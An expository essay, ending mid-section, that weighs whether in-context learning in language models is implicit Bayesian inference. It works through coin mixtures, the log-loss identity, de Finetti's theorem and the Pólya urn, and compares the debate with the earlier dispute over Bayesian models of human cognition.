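# Does Implicit Bayesian Inference Explain In-Context Learning?

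## The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, someone who wants to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable can give the model a few labelled reviews followed by a new one, and the model supplies the missing label. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known account of how this works. It proposes that pretraining text comes from many different sources, that a model has to infer which source produced a text in order to predict it, and that the examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. The Bayesian account is the thesis that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference over these sources.

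Many people accept the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, but critics object that it explains nothing because the same description fits any model that predicts its training data well. Part of the disagreement arises because people apply the word "Bayesian" to different things, so the definitions have to come first.

### Next-token prediction and the few-shot prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and zero if it gave 1. The log loss is the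 whole objective, with no separate reward for learning from examples.

A few-shot prompt gives a few input-output examples before the question. Xie and colleagues use one with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish". The two examples lead it to favor a nationality, although the prompt has no instruction to give one and the last line on its own could also continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw".

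This was puzzling because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and because the prompt looks little like ordinary text. A biography of Einstein goes on from his nationality to his occupation, while the prompt goes on to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-3, given prompts of this kind, still beat the previous best result on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, by 18%.

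### Two coins

A toy case can introduce the Bayesian vocabulary. Suppose the training text consists entirely of recorded coin flips. For each sequence, someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. The heads-heavy coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the tails-heavy coin with probability 1/3. The record does not show which coin was used.

A pretraining mixture describes the training data as sequences that each come from one of many sources, picked by chance. The latent task, which Xie and colleagues call a concept, is the unobserved variable that identifies the source of a sequence. Here it has only two values. The prior is the probability of each latent task without the prompt, which is 1/2 for each coin, and the posterior is its probability given the prompt.

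Suppose the prompt is heads, heads, tails, heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's prior by the probability that the coin would produce this exact sequence, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

| Coin | Prior | Probability of the four flips | Posterior | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-heavy | 1/2 | 8/81 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| Tails-heavy | 1/2 | 2/81 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

The posterior predictive is the next-token forecast that averages every task's forecast, weighted by the posterior:

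$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{next} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

For the coins, this gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. When sequences come from the mixture, no other forecast has a lower expected log loss. Much of the later argument depends on this.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin and each tail halves them, so after three heads and one tail the odds are 4 to 1. The sequence is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the flips does not affect its probability. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the prompt that keeps everything relevant to the prediction (here the difference between the two counts is enough). The average log loss is one bit on the first flip, when heads and tails are each forecast with probability 1/2, and falls to about 0.92 bits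 once the flips have identified the coin. The forecasts improve without any change to the predictor, which makes this a simple example of in-context learning.

The coin example comes from *A Research Question*, a research note that uses two emoji instead of heads and tails. The note's question is what a model trained this way will do with a sequence that is half one emoji and half the other. Neither coin fits such a sequence. This is a case of misspecification, meaning that no latent task in the mixture matches the source of the prompt. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior over the two coins, even though both are wrong.

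### Hidden Markov models and an exact fit

Xie and colleagues use hidden Markov models instead of coins. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of unseen states with fixed transition probabilities and emits a token at each step. A concept amounts to a set of these transition probabilities. In their example, Wikipedia biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To produce a document, the process picks a concept from the prior and runs the corresponding hidden Markov model. A later post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the idea more loosely, saying that the prompt lets the model "locate" a concept it acquired in pretraining.

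The theory's only assumption about the network is that it fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Under this assumption, the model's answer to a prompt is by definition the posterior predictive. The remaining step is to prove a fact about probability distributions, that the posterior concentrates on the right concept even though the prompt is an unusual sequence. For example, the jump between examples from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under the biography concept they share, so it could mislead the inference.

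The distinguishability condition deals with this by requiring the signal to exceed the noise for every rival to the prompt's true concept. The signal is how much more log loss the rival incurs than the true concept on average, summed over the tokens of one example. The noise is an upper bound on how far the unnatural joins between examples, and the unusual way each example starts, can tilt the comparison towards the rival. When the condition holds, further examples drive the odds against each rival towards infinity, much as a growing surplus of heads does with the coins, and the posterior concentrates on the true concept.

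It follows (Theorem 1) that as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top-ranked answer becomes the most probable answer for the task, and its error rate falls to the lowest that any predictor could reach. The theorem also requires that the true concept be in the mixture, which rules out misspecification, and that the prompt lie in the support of the pretraining distribution (the set of sequences with nonzero probability under that distribution).

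Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result, under additional assumptions, for cases where some rival concepts are too similar to the true one to satisfy the condition. In these cases, the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example. Longer inputs should therefore help, even when the extra text is irrelevant to how inputs map to outputs. They tested this prediction on GPT-3 with passages from LAMBADA. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples, 69.8% with five short ones, and 69.6% when the short ones were repeated to match the length of the long ones. These differences are in the predicted direction but are only about one percentage point, so they support the prediction weakly.

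The proof does not involve a transformer. Gabriel Poesia pointed out this gap in an early comment, reported in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. He noted that a Bayesian predictor reaches the lowest possible error rate, but a model with the same error rate need not behave like the Bayesian predictor. In the coin example, a rule that bets on whichever side has come up more often makes no more errors than the Bayesian forecaster, but it never arrives at 0.6. Ferenc Huszár objected in the same article that the theory makes very strong assumptions about how the prompt's task relates to the mixture, and that the task is closer to sequence completion than to classification.

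### The GINC experiments

To test whether real networks approximate the idealisation, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning). It has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents, totalling about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state pairs an entity, analogous to Einstein, with a property, analogous to nationality, and a fixed table maps the pair to a token. The concepts differ only in how likely each property is to follow another. GPT-2-style transformers did better on the prompts as the examples increased in number (up to 64) and length (up to ten tokens). LSTMs, an older recurrent design, also improved, which suggests that the effect comes from the structure of the data rather than from anything special about transformers.

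Three changes each removed the effect. When the training data contained only one concept, accuracy stayed flat however many examples the prompt held. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, so that every pair of neighbouring tokens occurred but no concepts lay behind them. Finally, a model trained on the normal five concepts failed on prompts from five concepts it had never met. The mixture of concepts is therefore necessary in this setting, and a Bayesian predictor with a prior over five concepts would have trouble with a sixth. But any learner that picks the closest match among memorised patterns could fail in the same cases, so the ablations are better evidence that in-context learning depends on a latent task in the data than that the model uses Bayes' rule.

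Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. On the version of GINC with a 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers reached the same validation loss, 1.33, but scored 81.2% and 84.7% on the prompts. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on pretraining loss. The evidence is weak because the intervals of ±7.1 and ±3.4 points overlap, and with a 150-token vocabulary the 12-layer model was marginally ahead. The LSTM is better evidence that pretraining loss does not determine accuracy on prompts. It had a slightly worse validation loss, 1.35, but scored 95.8%. The theory leaves out this difference by assuming that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly.

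These experiments are now dated. The largest model had 115 million parameters, and the scores measure only whether a model's first choice was right, not how close its probabilities were to the posterior predictive. Later researchers have preferred sources simple enough that they can compute the posterior predictive and compare it directly with the model's probabilities.

### Four readings of the claim

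The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference can be about the training data, the model's outputs, what its activations encode, or the steps it computes. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

As a claim about the training data, it means that the text comes from a mixture of latent tasks and that the prompt's task is among them. This is true of the coins and of GINC because they were built that way. For ordinary text it is a hypothesis. The Stanford AI Lab post bases it on coherence, arguing that because sentences in one document tend to share a topic and a format, something behind the document must tie them together. It is unclear what this something is. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) counts the lack of knowledge about the latent variable, and of control over it, as a major obstacle, and adds that even someone who knew the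 variable would not know how best to represent it. Whether the claim about the data is true does not depend on any model trained on the text.

The claim about outputs is that the model's predictions match the posterior predictive distribution of a specified mixture. The Bayes gap is the distance between the two. *A Research Question* defines implicit Bayesian inference in terms of outputs, as predictions indistinguishable from, or very close to, exact Bayesian predictions on data consistent with the pretraining mixture.

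There is good evidence from small models that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, equally likely, and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the transformer with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between two exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors was 2.290 bits. The comparison is looser for full-size language models. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that these models broadly follow posterior updates on biased coins, with deviations that come mainly from miscalibrated priors. Nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so earlier work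 could not tell Bayesian computation from learned heuristics, according to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025).

The claim about activations is that the network's internal state carries the posterior. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on, among other things, rolls of three differently loaded dice. They defined each die's task vector as the average hidden state after a long run of its rolls, minus the overall average. Partway through a sequence, the hidden state was close to a weighted mix of the three vectors (plus a component for the latest roll), and the weights tracked the exact posterior. When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the outputs moved towards the forecast implied by the new weights, with the divergence between outputs and forecast falling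 from 0.11 to 0.03. This intervention matters because an observer may be able to read a pattern off the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

The same work reports an exception. The researchers hid a string of balanced brackets among random digits and trained a transformer on the result to near-optimal loss. Its hidden states kept the whole history of brackets rather than settling into a task vector plus some recent tokens. So a transformer can predict almost optimally without representing its context as a mixture of task vectors.

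On the most demanding reading, the network computes its forecast by operations that correspond to Bayes' rule. The coin example shows how far this goes beyond the claim about outputs. A network could count heads minus tails and look up the forecast in a stored table, with 0.5 for a difference of zero and 0.6 for a difference of two. Its outputs would equal the posterior predictive on every sequence, and its activations would even encode the posterior, since the difference is the base-2 logarithm of the odds. But it would never multiply a prior by a likelihood. Feder and Urbanke apply this caution even to their own close matches: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

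*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) provides some evidence about the steps. It trained networks of 4,051 parameters on groups of three tokens. Each group consists of a cause, which is either plus or minus, and two effects, each of which matches the cause with some probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause matches it. A second effect that agrees raises the odds to 16 to 1, and one that disagrees brings them back to even. A Bayesian reasoner can calculate these odds by adding their logarithms. In the trained networks, attention combined the tokens into a coarse signal of which value the evidence favoured, and the final normalisation layer rescaled that signal into an approximate posterior. This also happened for combinations held out of training. These two stages are recognisable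 as Bayesian updating, though the model is tiny and handles only three short-lived variables.

Some who call in-context learning Bayesian make a weaker claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning that the model learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, during pretraining, and reuses it afterwards. On this view, the model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior at test time.

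The standard terms for this difference in cognitive science come from the vision scientist David Marr. His computational level of analysis concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is, while his algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps by which the system approximates that solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) puts Bayesian models of cognition at the computational level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns that it is tempting to assume that something like Bayes' rule produced any behaviour consistent with Bayesian inference. In Marr's terms, the claim about outputs is computational, and the claims about activations and steps are algorithmic.

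Proponents are aware of the charge that the Bayesian interpretation is empty. Yan and colleagues write that it is "not vacuous" because hidden states with the right geometry, followed by two more transformer blocks, are enough to approximate the posterior predictive. This shows that a transformer can make the approximation, but it doesn't address the critics' objection. They argue that a successful model was bound to look Bayesian, because pretraining aims at low log loss and the posterior predictive is the forecast with the lowest expected log loss. To answer them, a proponent has to say which of the four claims is at stake and show that it could have been false for a model already known to predict its training data well.

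## The argument that the claim is trivially true

The critics' argument that the Bayesian account is trivially true has five premises:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its expected log loss on the pretraining distribution, and has no other aim.
2. Of all possible forecasts, the posterior predictive of the mixture that produced the data has the lowest expected log loss.
3. Large language models come close to the lowest possible loss, so their forecasts come close to the posterior predictive.
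4. Even a model that falls well short is Bayesian for some prior, because every distribution over sequences is a mixture of some kind.
5. A description that would fit any successful predictor does not explain why a particular one learns in context.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the Bayesian account is true of any successfully trained model. Premise 4 is more damaging because it implies that the account is true whether or not training succeeded.

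### The log-loss identity

Suppose that training sequences follow a distribution P, and that a predictor Q gives token x the probability Q(x | c) after the context c. The predictor's expected log loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x \mid c)\log_2 Q(x \mid c) = -\sum_x P(x \mid c)\log_2 P(x \mid c) + \sum_x P(x \mid c)\log_2\frac{P(x \mid c)}{Q(x \mid c)}$$

The first sum on the right is the expected loss of a forecaster who uses P itself. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, written D(P ‖ Q), which is the average number of extra bits a forecaster loses by using Q when the tokens follow P. It is never negative. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the average of log(Q/P) under P cannot exceed log 1, which is zero. The divergence equals zero only when the two forecasts agree on every token. Averaging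 over contexts gives the identity:

$$\text{expected loss of } Q = \text{expected loss of } P + \text{expected } D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

So far there is no prior or posterior. They come in when P is a mixture. The conditional probability of the next token is the probability of the context followed by that token, divided by the probability of the context. Writing out both for a mixture with prior π gives

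$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{\text{task}} \pi(\text{task})\,P(c, x \mid \text{task})}{\sum_{\text{task}} \pi(\text{task})\,P(c \mid \text{task})} = \sum_{\text{task}} P(x \mid \text{task}, c)\,P(\text{task} \mid c)$$

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. The only predictor that reaches the minimum loss is therefore the one whose forecasts equal the posterior predictive, at least in contexts that can occur.

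The two coins from the previous section illustrate the size of the divergences. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.6, and a forecaster who uses it expects to lose 0.971 bits on the next flip. A forecaster who picks the likelier coin and forecasts 2/3 expects to lose 0.985 bits, and one who copies the observed frequency of 3/4 expects to lose 1.049 bits. The two divergences are the excess losses, 0.014 and 0.078 bits.

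This derivation doesn't depend on the architecture or the learning algorithm, so it holds for transformers, recurrent networks and lookup tables alike. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) use this generality to argue that in-context learning is a "mathematically inevitable consequence" of minimising next-token loss. In one of their toy datasets, sequences mention either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, never both. Transformers learned to predict whichever name had already appeared. The change came abruptly during training, as it did for a recurrent network trained on the same data.

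If the statistics of a sequence are the same at every position, the average uncertainty about the next token can only fall or stay level as the context grows. A model that reaches the minimum loss must therefore predict at least as well, on average, late in a sequence as early on. This argument is awkward for proponents of the Bayesian account because it derives the improvement with context without using a posterior.

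### Bayesian for some prior

Any language model can be described as doing Bayesian inference. Its next-token probabilities multiply together to give a probability for any whole sequence, so the model defines a distribution over sequences. That distribution can be treated as a mixture with a single latent task, whose prior probability is 1. The task's posterior probability is then also 1 after any prompt, and the posterior predictive is the same as the model's own prediction. Even an untrained network with random weights fits this description.

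A mixture of one is hardly a mixture, but insisting on more components doesn't help. At the other extreme, the latent task can be the identity of the entire sequence. For two flips from the two-coin mixture, the four possible sequences have these probabilities:

| Sequence | Prior | Posterior after a first head |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 5/18 | 5/9 |
| Heads, tails | 4/18 | 4/9 |
| Tails, heads | 4/18 | 0 |
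| Tails, tails | 5/18 | 0 |

Updating here means removing the sequences that the first flip ruled out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, which gives a probability of 5/9 for a second head. Reasoning about the coins gives the same number, since one head raises the probability of the heads-heavy coin to 2/3, and 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 is 5/9. The two mixtures have different priors and different latent tasks, but no sequence of flips could be evidence for one over the other.

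"Bayesian for some prior" excludes only incoherent predictors, meaning those whose forecasts do not all fit into a single probability distribution. In *Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2024) call a prediction rule implicitly Bayesian if it makes the same predictions as some Bayesian model, whether or not it has explicit priors and posteriors. They prove that an opponent can easily exploit an agent that bets by a rule outside this class. The label therefore has some content for prediction rules in general, but almost none for a language model that forecasts one token at a time from left to right, because forecasts made in one fixed order always multiply to give a single probability distribution.

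### De Finetti's theorem

A more interesting version of the converse starts from a symmetry. Bruno de Finetti showed that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, it has the same distribution as a mixture in which someone draws a hidden parameter θ once and then draws every item independently given θ:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)\,\pi(d\theta)$$

For a sequence of heads and tails, θ is a coin's bias and π is a prior over biases. The theorem assumes that reordering the flips doesn't change their probability, and from this it derives the bias, the prior and the independence of the flips given the bias. Although θ is called hidden, the infinite sequence determines it, since θ is the long-run fraction of heads.

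The theorem requires the sequence to be infinite. If a box holds one white ball and one black ball, and you draw both without putting the first back, white-then-black and black-then-white each have probability 1/2, so the order makes no difference. But no mixture of coins reproduces this, because a coin of any bias gives two matching flips at least half the time, and the two draws never match.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the theorem to sequence models. If a model's distribution over a series of items is exchangeable, its forecasts are posterior predictives for some prior, and generating further items amounts to drawing a parameter from the posterior. For example, if a model keeps generating coin flips, the frequency of heads will settle at some value, and the spread of those values over many runs shows the model's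 uncertainty about the coin's bias. Ye and Namkoong call their observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti, and they regard the link between in-context learning and Bayesian reasoning as folklore.

The theorem can fairly be called "tautological", but exchangeability is a real condition that models can fail to meet. Ye and Namkoong apply it to whole documents or question-answer pairs, and don't expect it to hold for tokens. *Deep de Finetti* (2023), which uses the theorem to motivate a search for topics in a model's representations, also notes that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax. Even with whole documents, a transformer with position information in its input is not automatically invariant to their order. Ye and Namkoong tried several ways to make it invariant, and found that changing which earlier positions the network could attend to worked best. Their modified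 network approximated the posterior better with 41 times fewer parameters.

Exchangeability also restricts how forecasts can change. With the two coins, the forecast after three heads and one tail is 0.6. Another head would raise it to 0.630 and another tail would lower it to 0.556. Weighting these by their forecast probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.6 again. A forecaster who learns from exchangeable data may change their forecast after each flip, but the average change they expect is zero. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, treat this condition, the martingale property, as a fundamental requirement of Bayesian learning from exchangeable data, and they report that language models violate it. A model that forecasts heads with probability 0.6 now, and would forecast 0.5 whatever came next, still counts as "Bayesian" with a single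 latent task, but not as Bayesian about a coin whose flips are exchangeable. Adding the assumption that order is irrelevant is therefore enough to make the claim refutable.

### The Pólya urn

An urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. After n draws, k of them white, the urn holds k + 1 white balls out of n + 2. The probability that the next ball is white is therefore

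$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Statisticians call this scheme a Pólya urn. The draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of the sequence, even though every draw changes the urn's contents. For example, white, white, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and black, white, white, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Reordering the draws rearranges the numerators but doesn't change the denominators, so the product stays the same.

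By de Finetti's theorem, then, some prior over coin biases must give the same forecasts. It is the uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the Bayesian's forecast is the average bias under the posterior:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After three heads and a tail, the Bayesian and the urn both give heads a probability of 2/3. The Bayesian integrates over infinitely many possible biases. The urn contains four white balls and two black ones, and nothing in it represents a bias, holds a prior or computes a posterior. The same is true of the network that counts flips and looks up its forecast in a stored table. Such a network is a realistic possibility, because Feder and Urbanke break Bayesian prediction down into a sufficient statistic and a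 map from that statistic to a forecast. For a simple kind of Markov chain, the statistic is a set of counts and the map is this same add-one rule.

The urn is also a problem for the claim about training data. A record of draws from the urn has the same distribution as a record of flips of a coin with a bias chosen uniformly at random, even though only the coin record appears to have a latent task. More data would not distinguish the two, but an intervention would. Forcing a white draw adds a white ball and changes the odds of every later draw, whereas forcing a flip to land heads leaves the coin's bias unchanged. Pretraining on passively collected text involves no such interventions. A model can predict as though a text had a hidden source even if its words simply influenced one another.

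Statisticians who start with forecasting rules and then ask what model, if any, the rules imply can accept all of this and still count the urn as Bayesian. *Exchangeability prediction*, a review of that tradition, describes predictive modelling as a way to bypass inferential models or to characterise them.

### How far the premises hold

The pretraining objective is log loss, but developers usually train chat models further with other objectives. The argument therefore applies directly only to the model at the end of pretraining.

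The identity is a theorem, but it concerns an average over one particular distribution. Contexts with probability zero contribute nothing to that average, so the identity does not constrain forecasts in them. Rare contexts contribute very little. If a predictor loses ten extra bits in a context that occurs once in a billion, its expected loss rises by a hundred-millionth of a bit. An abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge makes the same point about prompts unlike the training data, for which pretraining only weakly constrains what a model does.

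The triviality argument is weaker for few-shot prompts, because they are unlike ordinary text and the identity gives the least assurance about such prompts. For the same reason, the theorem of Xie and colleagues requires their distinguishability condition as well as the identity, so their conclusion is not just a restatement of low log loss.

It is also somewhat unclear which distribution the identity applies to. Taken literally, the mixture that produced the finite training set gives equal weight to each document in it, and the latent task is which document is being predicted. A model that exactly minimised the training loss for that mixture would reproduce documents from memory and have no defined prediction for a new one. Proponents mean the wider distribution from which the documents came. Training mostly on text the model hasn't seen before pushes it towards that wider distribution,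 but where data are limited, something besides the loss has to favour generalising over memorising. The obvious candidates are the architecture and the learning algorithm, which the derivation left out.

The premise that models come close to the minimum is empirical, and it is the weakest premise in the argument from success. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explicitly states the idealisations behind it: unlimited capacity, unlimited pretraining data, and a class of models rich enough to approximate the Bayesian predictor. Real training has none of these. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the Bayes gap on tasks simple enough for the exact posterior to have a formula. The gap generally shrank as the number of pretraining prompts grew, and as the prompts got longer. This is evidence for convergence, but the gap at any given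 scale still has to be measured.

Feder and Urbanke have a case in which a network trained on a mixture failed to act on its structure. Each token was a label for a hidden pair, one member with two possible values and the other with eight, which makes 16 labels. The two members followed independent Markov chains, and a freshly drawn table assigned pairs to labels in every sequence. A predictor that works out which labels belong together has far fewer transition probabilities to learn. They measured regret, the extra loss per token relative to a predictor that knows the source's parameters, after 1,024 tokens:

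| Predictor | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian that knows tokens are pairs | 0.0378 |
| Eight-layer transformers, trained for longer (two runs) | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Bayesian that treats the 16 labels as unstructured | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.1430 and 0.1335 |

All four transformers learned from sequences with the paired structure. Judged by loss, the two-layer networks ended up near a Bayesian predictor with the wrong latent tasks, and only the deeper ones approached the Bayesian predictor for the mixture that had produced their data. All four networks are therefore "Bayesian for some prior", but "Bayesian for the pretraining mixture" describes two of them poorly. Whether the more specific claim was a good description depended on the size of the network and the amount of training, neither of which appears in the identity.

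Nobody can draw up such a table for natural language, because the minimum loss for human text is unknown. We therefore can't tell how much of a model's loss is unavoidable. Even a small average gap between a model's loss and the minimum can include large gaps on individual tokens. An average of 0.01 bits per token, for example, could come from a gap of one bit on one token in a hundred, so a model could be "approximately Bayesian" on average but far from Bayesian on some tokens.

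The converse, that every coherent predictor is Bayesian for some prior, is certainly true, but it is weaker than what most proponents mean. Xie and colleagues, for instance, had in mind concepts that many documents share, not a single latent task with a prior probability of 1. Premise 4 defeats only proponents who insist that a prior exists without specifying it.

The remaining philosophical premise, that a description true of every successful predictor explains nothing, seems too strong. Biologists often explain a trait by showing that selection would produce it under given conditions, whatever the genetic details. Ronald Fisher's account of the sex ratio is the standard example. When one sex is rarer, its members leave more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back towards one to one. The argument applies to both birds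 and mammals, although their mechanisms of sex determination differ, and biologists value it for this generality. It also depends on conditions that can fail. W. D. Hamilton pointed out that when brothers compete with one another to mate with their sisters, selection should favour broods of mostly daughters, and many parasitic wasps have such broods.

In the same way, the identity can explain why a model that nobody trained to learn from examples does so anyway. Its training data came from sources that differ from one another, and no predictor can reach a low loss on such data without adjusting to the source at hand. This explanation requires that what a model can learn in context depend on the data, and Riechers and colleagues found that it does. They trained transformers on flips of a single biased coin, where earlier flips carry no information about later ones, and the models' loss did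 not fall with context. On sequences in which a 1 never follows a 1, the loss fell after one token of context and then stopped falling.

The critics are right that the identity doesn't explain how transformers reach a low loss, or why one architecture learns in context sooner than another, because it assumes the low loss. But these questions are different from the one at issue here.

### What naming a mixture adds

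Defenders of the account reply that it stops being trivial once someone specifies a mixture. Feder and Urbanke treat the Bayesian predictor for a stated family of sources and a stated prior as a "quantitative, falsifiable reference". They work out its behaviour before measuring the transformer's, and point out that each of the resulting predictions could turn out to be false of a trained network. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) similarly derives an expression for how performance should change with the number of examples if the model is a Bayesian learner, then checks how well the expression fits actual behaviour.

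Riechers and colleagues give an example of what a specific mixture can predict. Suppose the training data come from three equally likely coins, with biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the test sequence comes from the fair one. Before any flips, a Bayesian predictor forecasts heads with probability 1/2, and its expected loss is one bit, the minimum for a fair coin. After the first flip, the forecast moves to 7/12 if the coin landed heads or 5/12 if it landed tails, and the expected loss rises to 1.020 bits. After two flips it is 1.031 bits. It returns to one bit only when there have been enough flips to rule out the biased coins. The account therefore predicts that the first few examples should make this model's predictions worse. The transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on coins of this kind did get worse at first and then recover.

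A critic can answer that this too follows from low loss on the three-coin data. It does, but the prediction also depends on the choice of coins. A mixture containing only the fair coin predicts a flat line at one bit, and a network trained equally well on that mixture would have produced one. The more serious worry is that a modeller might choose the coins after seeing the curve. Psychologists have argued over the same practice in Bayesian models of human thinking.

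This exchange suggests that the Bayesian account has content only to the extent that its stated prior, latent tasks and tolerance for error rule out possible results. If any of the three is missing, the claim may rule out nothing. If the account doesn't specify the latent tasks, the single-component mixture satisfies it. If it specifies the tasks but not the prior, a modeller can shift weight among the tasks until the forecast fits. If it states no tolerance, a model can count as "approximately" Bayesian however large the remaining gap is.

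Two of the mixtures already described show why a tolerance means little without a statement of which prompts it covers. After three heads and a tail, the two-coin prior forecasts 0.6 and the uniform prior 0.667. Suppose a model outputs 0.63. That agrees with both priors at a tolerance of 0.1 and with neither at 0.01. After ten heads in a row, the two-coin forecast is still just under 2/3, because neither coin has a higher chance of heads than that. The uniform prior gives 11/12, so no output can be within 0.1 of both forecasts.

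Published versions of the Bayesian account differ greatly in how much they rule out. The claim that a small transformer matches a Bayesian forecaster to within a hundredth of a bit on a specified set of coins rules out nearly every other forecaster. Xie and colleagues give the general form of a mixture but don't say which concepts natural text contains, so their theory predicts the direction of some effects, such as an advantage for longer examples, but not the output for a particular prompt. The critics are right that the claim that GPT-3 does implicit Bayesian inference is empty if it doesn't specify a prior, tasks or a tolerance.

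## The earlier dispute over Bayesian models of human cognition

Cognitive scientists argued about whether Bayesian models rule anything out long before language models could learn from prompts. Their models covered word learning, causal reasoning, memory and vision, among other topics. In a typical study, researchers assume a person has a prior over some hypotheses, update it with Bayes' rule, and compare the posterior with people's answers in an experiment. Between 2011 and 2015, critics and defenders of this work discussed most of the objections that people now raise against the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

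### Explanation without mechanism

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love used the term "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without describing the psychological or neural processes behind it. They compared this approach with behaviourism, which confined psychology to the relations between stimuli and responses. A purely rational model also relates evidence to answers without specifying the steps in between, but it assumes that the answers are good ones.

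They also called Bayesian inference itself "conceptually trivial". The strong assumptions are in the set of hypotheses and in the algorithm that approximates the posterior when exact calculation is infeasible. In the two-coin example, knowing that a forecaster uses Bayes' rule tells you very little about her, but if you also know that she considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3, you know that no run of heads can push her forecast above 2/3. Jones and Love complained that modellers did not make clear which of their assumptions were claims about the mind and which were implementation details.

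Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that nobody holds the view. They wrote that Bayesian cognitive scientists care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, and compare rival models rigorously. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, objected that some of their commentators contradicted themselves by claiming that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanism while holding that researchers should evaluate them only at the computational level.

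The denial that anyone holds the fundamentalist view was too sweeping. The psychologist John Anderson, whose "rational analysis" inspired much of this work, had written in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". And whatever researchers care about in general, a given model may not include a mechanism. The theory of Xie and colleagues, for example, doesn't include one.

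### Adjustable priors

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, made the charge closest to the one about language models. A Bayesian modeller chooses a prior, a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) and often a utility function (the value of each outcome). Bowers and Davis argued that modellers can alter all three arbitrarily until the model fits the data, which makes the models unfalsifiable. They added that the models rarely predict data better than simpler non-Bayesian ones.

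Anderson's model of how people sort unlabelled objects into categories shows how much can depend on a prior. After n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

$$P(\text{new category}) = \frac{1-c}{(1-c) + cn}$$

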